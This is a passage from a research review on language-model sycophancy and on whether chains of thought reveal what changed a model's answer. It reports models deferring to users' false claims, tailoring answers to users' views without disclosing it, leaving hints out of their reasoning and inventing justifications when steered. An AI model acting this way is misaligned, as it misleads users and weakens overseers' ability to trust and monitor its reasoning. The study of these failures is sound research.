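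Treating opinions as evidence explains most of this pattern. The user's opinion has slightly more influence than the friend's, which could reflect mild accommodation or an assumption that the person asking has thought about the question.

### Taking the audience away

The user is both a source of information and the person who reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues separated these roles by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief appeared in the prompt in both conditions and drew the models toward the wrong answer by a similar amount in each.

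Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked that the models understood who would receive the answer. They also added a side task with two options, one that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number of points regardless. The models used the information about the audience when it affected which option was best.

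This is good evidence against approval-seeking in the moment, where a model would give the user one answer and a private grader another. But the prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so a model that agrees with users because it expects a reward for their approval would have had no reason to agree in either condition. A stronger test would also vary whether the user's rating counted toward the score.

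The result also doesn't rule out a habit that approval created during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this can increase agreement. In an idealized version of the process, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x changes according to

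p(after) ∝ p(before) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, β is 1, and every agreeing reply has a reward one point higher than every correcting reply. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate to 54%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set produced more agreement.

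A model trained almost entirely on replies meant for users would have had little reason to learn to answer a private grader differently. It could then keep agreeing even when no user will see the answer, much as people sometimes come to believe what they first said to please a listener. Both explanations would then apply, since the model would have learned to agree because agreement won approval, and would now give the user's opinion too much weight.

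### Wishes instead of beliefs

A user's wish is a better test of accommodation than a user's belief, because wanting an answer to be true is no evidence that it is. Shapira and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Llama abandoned its correct answer 57.7% of the time after a wish, compared with 57.4% after statements of belief or doubt. For Qwen the figures were 73.6% and 51.3%.

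If these models were only weighing evidence, the wishes should have had almost no effect. Obedience may explain part of the result, because some of the wishes, such as "Please let it be" followed by an option, are close to instructions. The models responded differently to wishes and beliefs when a system prompt told them to consider whether the user's claims were correct. In Llama, the prompt cut the rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for beliefs and doubts. The test with wishes is worth repeating on larger models because its result is the clearest sign in the study that something other than evidence was changing the answers.

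### Removing a thousand weights

The researchers used the same two models to ask whether deference to users and useful updating depend on the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress a sycophantic answer:

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is higher when the model is less likely to give that answer, so a large positive estimate means that the weight supports the answer. They averaged this estimate over 512 examples in which the model gave in to the user, and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights, out of billions, to zero.

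Removing the selected weights lowered Llama's rate of giving in on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Both models still performed about as well on general tests of reading, knowledge and programming, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right and the model was wrong. A reliable source naming the correct answer raised the log odds of that answer by 6.1 in the original Llama, but by only 2.9 after the removal. None of the examples used to select the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

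The researchers then selected weights using only claims from reliable sources. This recovered 39% of the original set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with different examples recovered 85% and 70%, while selecting for factual recall recovered about 1%. Deference and useful updating therefore share some, but far from all, of their weights.

The experiment supports the idea that deference is a faulty form of updating, but it doesn't settle why the user's opinion influences the model so much. A tendency to please users might change the answer through the same weights that help the model adopt any answer named in the prompt. Removing those weights would then reduce both behaviours.

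### Resisting users and accepting corrections

Because the two behaviours are connected, a model can appear less sycophantic simply by being harder to persuade. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a claim when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source. The claim was wrong in half the questions and corrected the model's mistake in the other half.

| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts a credible source's claim |
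|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was much better at resisting users but far less willing to accept a credible correction. This isn't necessarily a fault, because Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers. A model that is 99% sure of one of two answers should still be about 92% sure after a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees. The researchers acknowledge that differences in confidence could explain the pattern across models.

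They therefore also compared each model with itself. System prompts that warned only about deferring to users also made models less likely to follow other sources. The reductions in deference to users and to other sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the four larger models), which is harder to explain by differences in confidence.

Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On fact-checking questions, the training made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting mistakes after reading a reference note fell by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, though, the same training reduced giving in by 42 points and increased corrections by 10.

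Ma and colleagues also presented the reference notes as the user's own claims, beginning with "I think". Before any of this training, every model corrected fewer mistakes on average when the same information was presented this way. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the rate fell from 54% to 40%. If these models were mainly accommodating the user, the notes should have been more persuasive in the user's voice.

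A good test has to measure whether a model gives in selectively. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, combine the rate at which a model concedes when the user is right (H) with the rate when the user is wrong (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A model that concedes to 80% of correct users and 20% of mistaken ones scores about 1.7. A model that concedes equally often to both groups scores zero, no matter how often that is. Two versions of GPT-6 Luna scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while Llama 3.3 70B conceded at least 96% of the time to both groups.

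Telling models to revise an answer only after rechecking it or seeing evidence mostly made them concede less to all users, whether right or wrong. When users claimed authority, Llama's concessions to mistaken users fell from 97% to 11%, but its concessions to correct users also fell from 99% to 38%. One weakness of these scores is that a user who disagrees with the model can be right only on questions the model got wrong, and the model may be less sure of those answers, even though Basta and colleagues kept only questions that it answered consistently.

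*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a test that puts pressure and evidence in the same prompt. The user insists on one answer, a supplied passage supports another, and the model's original answer was a third. The model's choice shows whether it followed the user, followed the passage or kept its original answer.

### When an opinion is barely evidence

The main experiments by Shapira and colleagues used questions with a known answer and asked for only the letter of an option, so they don't test the reasons a model writes or how it responds when there is no agreed answer. People are often right about facts, so a user's factual belief deserves some weight. An author's pride in a poem is much weaker evidence of its quality. If that pride greatly changed the model's judgment of the poem, the change would be hard to explain as a response to evidence, as with the sample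 size in the four-day-week study.

The weight-removal experiment gives another reason not to apply the factual results to feedback. Removing the weights reduced deference on factual questions but didn't consistently reduce overly positive feedback or reversals of moral judgments. The average rate of positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems barely changed in Llama (49.4% to 49.9%) and rose in Qwen (42.2% to 47.9%). Agreeing with a false fact and praising weak work may therefore have different causes.

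An audience test could also help. A model could assess an essay either for its author or for an editor, with the author's hopes stated in both prompts. Tact is a good reason to word the author's version more kindly, but not to tell only the editor about a gap in the argument.

A user's preferences sometimes belong in the answer to a question about values. If someone asks whether to take a job with shorter hours and lower pay, the right advice depends partly on how much they value free time. Changing the advice to reflect that is neither sycophancy nor an inference from evidence. But if someone asks whether they were wrong to break a promise to a colleague, the colleague's interests matter too, and the user's wish to hear that they did nothing wrong shouldn't decide the answer.

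### When the user wanted an advocate

A model may also side with the user because it took the message as a request to argue one side. That is unlikely in a multiple-choice test that asks for a single letter, but quite possible with an open-ended request. Botas and colleagues give the example of someone who has to defend school uniforms in a debate and asks for talking points, and writing them isn't sycophantic. But if a doctor says a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge, a model with reason to think the doctor is mistaken should say so.

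Botas and colleagues used two AI judges to select requests like the doctor's, where an accurate view matters. All 18 models still followed the user's view more when carrying out a task than in conversation. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19, and GLM-5.2's rose from 28 to 70. Some of this increase may be legitimate even in these requests, because text written for the user to publish doesn't necessarily express the model's own assessment. But a model can complete a task without repeating the mistakes in the request. When one user requested a sign with an exaggerated figure in a health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 used one that the research supported.

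In the four-day-week example, a tester could ask for "a neutral assessment, not an argument for my side". If supporters and opponents still got different judgments of the sample size, a misunderstanding of the request would be an unlikely explanation. If the difference disappeared, the cause would remain unclear, because the instruction might have clarified the request or made the model less accommodating.

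## Can the backward reasoning be caught by reading it?

The easiest way to look for backward reasoning is to read what the model wrote. The text may give the user's opinion as a reason for the answer, or it may contain a bad step or apply a standard inconsistently. Readers catch many cases this way, but a chain of thought can be sound even when the model chose its conclusion to match what the user wanted.

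### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had chosen.

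Yanda Chen and colleagues measured this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then counted how often a model that switched to the hinted option acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, which repeats the method on other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

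*Lie to Me* covers 12 open models and 498 questions, and its hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times when the hint was added as text, and they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared ways of judging the same 10,276 reasoning chains. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sent any chain without a match to a panel of AI judges. In a stricter test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer.

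| Type of hint | What the prompt contained | Acknowledged (phrase search and panel) | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
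| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor. In 883 of 2,034 chains, the first method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, while the reverse happened twice. Those 883 chains mention the professor but don't appear to rely on the professor's opinion. In the four-day-week example, a similar chain might note that the user supports the policy and then defend the sample size on its merits. The mention would still give an auditor a reason to ask the question again without the user's opinion, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the opinion had changed the answer.

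The method also affects which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the first method and seventh by the second.

Tests that use a professor's opinion as the hint are also a poor guide to how models treat a user's opinion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested authority and sycophancy as separate types of hint, with about 110 replies for each. Models acknowledged the authority hints 71.8% of the time but the sycophancy hints only 43.6% of the time, although they followed the sycophancy hints more often than any other type (45.5%). When asked, they confirmed seeing the hint 89.1% of the time, so they had usually noticed it.

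A reader who sees only the reply can miss mentions of the hint that appear in the thinking section. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched the two separately for words connected with the hint. When a professor's opinion had changed the answer, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both places and 38.7% only in the thinking. A keyword search is crude, because it also counts passages that mention the professor only to disagree. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking sections and in none of its replies, across all types of hint.

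### Do the figures hold for newer models?

DeepSeek-R1's 39% disclosure rate has been hard to reproduce. *Lie to Me* found a rate of 74.8%, and suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that its judge applied a broader standard. Researchers who repeated Chen and colleagues' test in 2026, mainly to study newer Claude models, couldn't match the R1 results either. They got a rate close to the published one with an older AI judge, but a newer judge found much more disclosure in the same transcripts.

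The newer Claude models still followed hints in that replication, though less often when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever switched to a wrong answer just because the user suggested it. When the Claude models followed a hint, they were more likely to disclose it if it was wrong. This helps readers somewhat in catching errors, but they are less likely to see that a model followed the user's preference when that preference happens to lead to the right answer.

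In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested preferences more like support for a four-day week. They gave 15 open models questions that people with different outlooks might answer differently, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt either summarized the user's outlook or included material that revealed it, such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. An AI judge then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter requirement than mentioning the user's outlook.

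All 15 models stated their decision to adapt the answer to the user's outlook more often when the prompt summarized that outlook than when they had to infer it. They also stated it more often when the information came from the user's message than when it came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1 32B). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often. An assistant that learns a user's politics by searching their email may therefore be especially likely to adapt its answer without saying so.

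Some of that apparent adaptation may be coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. Each question appeared with each of two opposing user outlooks, so a model that ignored the user's outlook would still match it about half the time. Those matches would involve no decision to side with the user, so the model would have no such decision to disclose.

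### Asking the model afterwards

An auditor can also ask a model for its reasons after it has chosen an answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with shoppers. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked models to explain answers that a hint had changed. When the hint was a professor's endorsement, Llama 3.1 8B credited the endorsement 36% of the time, GPT-4o 54%, Qwen 2.5 7B 66% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%.

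Asking more pointedly, for the true reason and for any hint from outside the question, raised Llama's rate to 59%. GPT-4o's rate fell to 42%, but that is a difference of only six answers out of 50 and could easily be chance.

Alon and colleagues also varied the occupation of the person giving the hint. When a Stanford professor's hint changed Llama's answer, Llama credited the professor 21% of the time. When a taxi driver's hint changed the answer, Llama credited the driver only 2% of the time. The taxi driver's hint changed answers about half as often as the professor's. Nisbett and Wilson's account of people would predict this pattern, because an expert's opinion is a more plausible reason for an answer than a taxi driver's.

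### What does a missing mention prove?

A hint can change a model's answer by influencing its chain of thought, even if the chain of thought never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), and argue that researchers often mistake an incomplete account for an unfaithful one. We would expect this pattern in nudged reasoning, where the reader sees the real steps but not what biased them.

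Zaman and Srivastava also found that allowing models more computation made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits. This is hard to reconcile with the original study by Chen and colleagues, in which the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. However, models may write more about questions that are difficult for them.

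Disclosure may also become harder to check in the most capable models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. None of the three leading developers they reviewed publishes all five measures they recommend, which include faithfulness.

### Signs in the text

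Reasoning that never mentions the user's opinion may still favor it in ways a reader can see. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, looked for this in five models that answer questions about images. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer. AI judges compared the model's reasoning with and without this pressure, and called it sycophantic if the model treated the user's claim as a reason to rework its reasoning without checking the claim against the image.

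The first sign depended on the task. When asked what time a clock showed, models usually first changed their description of the picture. On questions about racial stereotypes, they usually first mentioned what the user believed. The judges agreed less about where the change began than about whether there was one, so these patterns are tentative.

Hedging was not a dependable sign. Some models presented the change as a second look at the image, and others as a reconsideration of their argument. One gave in with almost no hedging that the researchers' software could detect. A reader who learned to spot the signs in one model could easily miss them in another.

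These changes in the reasoning affected the answer. In three of the models, the researchers replaced the pressured reasoning with the model's own earlier, correct reasoning, while leaving the user's claim in the prompt. On mathematics problems, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct again. On pathology images, only 31.4% did, perhaps because those answers depend less on a long derivation.

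Unlike an ordinary reader, the judges knew the correct answer and could see how the model had reasoned before the user objected. A revised description of a clock face looks suspicious next to the original, but not on its own.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Models can reason this way even when the user hasn't given an opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Models sometimes answered "no" to both, which is a contradiction, and gave a plausible argument each time.

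In the paper's main example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". The same comparison should have led it to answer "yes" when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Instead it wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

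The standard here clearly changes with the conclusion, like calling 140 employees adequate for one user and too few for another. The conclusion here seems to come from a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on a certain type of question. Training models to please people can't fully explain the effect, because it was slightly more common in Llama 3.1 70B before any training as an assistant (3.25% of pairs) than in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2.09%).

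The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors followed its general lean on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of GPT-4o mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.04% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's when it used extended thinking. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous after their checks, so the very low rates could come from unclear questions.

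Besides switching arguments, models often changed the facts. A model might give a film one release date when asked if it came out before another film, and a different date when asked if it came out after. This could be innocent, since the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls. But that can't explain every case, because in a typical model about 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a new argument with no such change in the facts.

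Reading a single chain of reasoning can sometimes expose an unsupported step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which didn't work, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upward. The text contained no such examination, and in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. A careful reader could notice the gap from this transcript alone, but the gap wouldn't show what had led the model to its answer, which was correct.

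### How well do automatic readers do?

Developers would need software to read millions of transcripts. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts from eight of their models and rate how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Its ratings had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the prompt and final answer improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the user's message contained the preference, and by no detectable amount when a tool supplied it.

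In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used 1,303 chains of thought from four models, answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Human annotators had labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, and the study tested automatic readers against those labels. GPT-4o mini read each question and response without the correct answer and scored the reasoning from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness.

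| Chains of thought | Number | Share labelled unfaithful | AUC of the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,303 | 26% | 0.78 |
| With a correct answer | 789 | 14% | 0.83 |
| With a wrong answer | 514 | 45% | 0.68 |

The overall figure is less impressive than it looks. Wrong answers came with unfaithful reasoning much more often than correct ones, so knowing only whether each answer was wrong gives an AUC of 0.70. The judge did better than that, but it was weakest on the wrong answers, which account for 69% of the unfaithful chains. Among wrong answers, it would score a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one only about two times in three.

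The annotators may have been able to see which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their labels. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the labelling may partly explain why unfaithful reasoning was concentrated among wrong answers.

### A score that points the wrong way

Researchers have also tried to detect unfaithful reasoning by deleting parts of it. The idea is that if an answer really came from the written steps, removing a step should make the answer less likely. For a chain with T steps and answer a, the score that Angdembay and colleagues tested is

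score = (1/T) · Σᵢ | P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i) |

Faithful chains tended to score lower than unfaithful ones, even though a higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The AUC was 0.35, well below chance, and 0.33 on correct answers alone.

The triangle problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has solved it and gives 30 cm a probability of 95% with every step in place. If the step that finds the third side is deleted, the model can work out the 13 cm again, so the probability falls only to 90%. If the other steps are just as easy to replace, the score is 0.05. Now suppose a weaker model can't solve the problem and has built its steps around an answer the user suggested. It can't replace a missing step, so the probability it gives that answer falls from 95% to 55% whenever one is deleted. The score is 0.40, so the rationalization looks far more faithful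 than the real solution.

The deletion score therefore seems to measure how much the model needs its written steps to repeat the answer, not whether those steps first produced it. Among wrong answers, where the model often couldn't solve the problem either way, the score did about as well as guessing (0.47).

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a separate test where they knew a hint had preceded the change of answer. The AUC was 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the faithful chains in that test came from problems the models had already solved without help, and those chains should score low if the explanation is right.

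### When the derivation is flawless

Two responses from the same test show the basic limit of reading. Llama answered an algebra problem with option E, which was wrong. When the user suggested B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. Someone who read only the second response would have no reason to doubt it.

Even both responses together don't prove that the hint produced the derivation. The model solved 59% of such problems when asked them once more without the hint, so some of the flawless derivations may have been real solutions that it would have found anyway.

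How much a reader can learn from a text depends on how much more likely that text is if the suggestion caused the answer. In terms of odds,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | suggestion caused the answer) / P(text | it didn't)

In the invented stance-swap results, 72 of 100 replies to the supporter were favourable to the study. If 22 of those depended on the supporter's opinion, an auditor who hasn't yet read a particular favourable reply should put the chance that it is one of the 22 at 31%. Suppose the reply calls 140 employees an adequate sample. If such remarks are equally common among the 22 and the other 50, the chance is still 31%. If the reply doesn't mention that the study had no control group, and that omission is twice as common among the 22, the odds rise from 22:50 to 44:50 and the chance to 47%. An auditor who accused the model of bias on that evidence would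 still be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A false premise or an invented check counts against a reply whatever caused it, but a reader can't tell from a sound argument whether the model would have made it for someone else. For example, Gemini's remark about continents seems merely pedantic unless the reader also sees that Gemini compared hemispheres when asked the opposite question.

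## Is the answer settled before the reasoning starts?

A model has often settled on its answer before it starts reasoning, at least on questions it can answer from memory or by a quick judgment. Researchers can record a model's activations just before its chain of thought begins and use them to predict its final answer. These predictions are sometimes almost perfect on simple yes-or-no questions, but they are usually much less accurate on problems that take several steps. Most of this evidence comes from questions in which no user expressed an opinion, so it doesn't show that models settle early on the answer a user wants.

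### How an answer probe works

The probe that Cox and colleagues built is the difference between two averages. They recorded the activations at the end of every prompt, on the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe's direction is

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Here μ(yes) is the average of the activations from runs that ended in "yes", and μ(no) is the average from runs that ended in "no". The score for a new case with activations x is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

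s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A score of 1 means that x and w point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Real activations contain more than a thousand numbers, but the method works the same way with two. Suppose two runs that ended in "yes" had activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two that ended in "no" had (0, 3) and (2, 5). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 4), so w is (3, −2). A new case at (4, 1) scores

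(4 × 3 − 1 × 2) / (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.67

while one at (1, 3) scores about −0.26. The probe therefore predicts that the first is more likely to end in "yes".

Suppose these predictions are right and the test includes two more cases, one that ended in "yes" and scored 0.10, and one that ended in "no" and scored 0.25. A "yes" case can be paired with a "no" case in four ways, and the "yes" case scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

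### Questions with no user opinion

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks. For each task, they used 500 questions to find the probe's direction and another 500 to test it. They shuffled which answer was labelled A and which B, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the letter the model would choose.

| Task | Example | Average change in accuracy from reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
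|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social judgments | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | −0.2 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | Given the order of three books, is the black one leftmost? | +9.7 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

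On the first two tasks, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, so they must have detected more than which answer was correct. Qwen 2.5 3B got only 79% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.8. The actual AUC was 0.996, so the activations also predicted most of the model's mistakes.

The models often gave the same answer without their reasoning. For each combination of model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed.

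But an answer that a model has before it starts writing can still change. The researchers also replaced the models' reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed 52% to 78% of answers, depending on the model.

Cox and colleagues suggest that answers to the logic questions were harder to predict because the models worked them out while reasoning. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. Reasoning improved accuracy on sports questions almost as much as on logic questions, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic questions (24 points), but its answers were the most predictable before it started. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable (lowest AUC). In a weak model, an unpredictable answer may just mean that its reasoning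 is unfocused.

None of these prompts contained a user's opinion or a hint, so accommodating the user can't explain why the models settled on an answer early.

### Steering toward the other answer

Cox and colleagues then used steering to check whether this direction affects the answer. In the two-number example, adding w to the "no" case at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 1), where the "yes" case was. If w affects the answer, the model should now be more likely to say "yes".

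Any large disturbance could change an answer by confusing the model, so the test needs a control. In the example, the direction (2, 3) is as long as w and at right angles to it. Adding it moves the activations as far as adding w does, but not along w. The researchers chose a random direction of this type for each question.

For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering in random directions. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, where random steering had less effect. In the smaller models, strong random steering changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if it made the models choose between two options at random.

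Steering also changed what the models wrote. In one example, a model steered toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer it then gave. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify the reasoning behind answers that steering had made wrong. In a random sample of 200, 54% contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from the premises. Another 24% contained a false premise that supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example, and 20% had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. When GPT-5 mini classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 82% of the time.

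The researchers argue that steering didn't simply damage the models' reasoning, because a damaged model would be unlikely to invent exactly the premise its answer needed. The argument is reasonable for the coherent cases, but those were a minority.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly, without altering a decision made before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have changed the early decision.

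It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Translating it into words tended to produce general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, rather than answer labels. If steering makes the model treat an odd sentence as more plausible, the model might be reasoning from that misjudgment rather than justifying an answer it had already reached.

### Do reasoning models settle early too?

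The five models above write out their reasoning when asked. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the written steps could matter more. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on the anachronism questions but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had almost no more effect than random directions did, even on the anachronism questions. The researchers suggest that this model determines its answer largely while writing.

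Reasoning models do seem to settle some other decisions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision about whether to use a software tool to handle a request. They tested Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B on two collections of requests. Just before the reasoning began, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three.

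The probe's predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then improved until they were nearly perfect at the end. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the model's decision, or the first prediction may have been wrong.

Steering was more effective here than in GPT-OSS 20B. At the strongest setting, it changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the collection and whether the researchers steered toward or away from using a tool. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

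In one case, a user asked Qwen3 4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using a tool, it reasoned that the user wanted to hear the song and that the volume function was available, then set the volume to 100. For the same collection of requests, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 responses in which steering had made the model use a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify its decision.

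This is good evidence that a reasoning model will sometimes construct a justification for a decision imposed on it. It doesn't show how often models do so without steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues also began steering while the model was still processing the prompt, whereas Cox and colleagues began afterwards, which may help explain their different results.

### Predicting a switch to the hinted answer

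Mirtaheri and Belkin studied something closer to a user with an opinion, because their prompts included hints. They tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. The hint attributed an answer to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier reply, or marked it as correct in a tag attached to the question. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded any response whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

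Their probes predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, using only the activations from just before the reasoning. These probes were more flexible than the difference between two averages and usually worked better than simple linear probes. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* had previously found that probes could predict hint-following early in the reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5 7B.

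The researchers also compared their probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the whole response. For responses that gave the hinted answer, the task was to tell whether the model that wrote them had switched to that answer or would have chosen it anyway. Probes used before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes used after the reasoning did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A more capable model might have done better than GPT-5 nano.

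These results suggest the probes could be useful as an early warning, but they don't show that the answer came before the reasons, because the "motivated" label the probes predict covers gradual switches as well as immediate ones.

A probe can also predict a switch without detecting a settled answer, because a model is more easily influenced on some questions than on others. Suppose a model is unsure about half the questions and switches on 60% of those, but on only 10% of the rest. A probe that detects only whether the model is unsure would have an AUC of about 0.77, well within the reported range, even though it would provide no evidence about when the model chose its answer.

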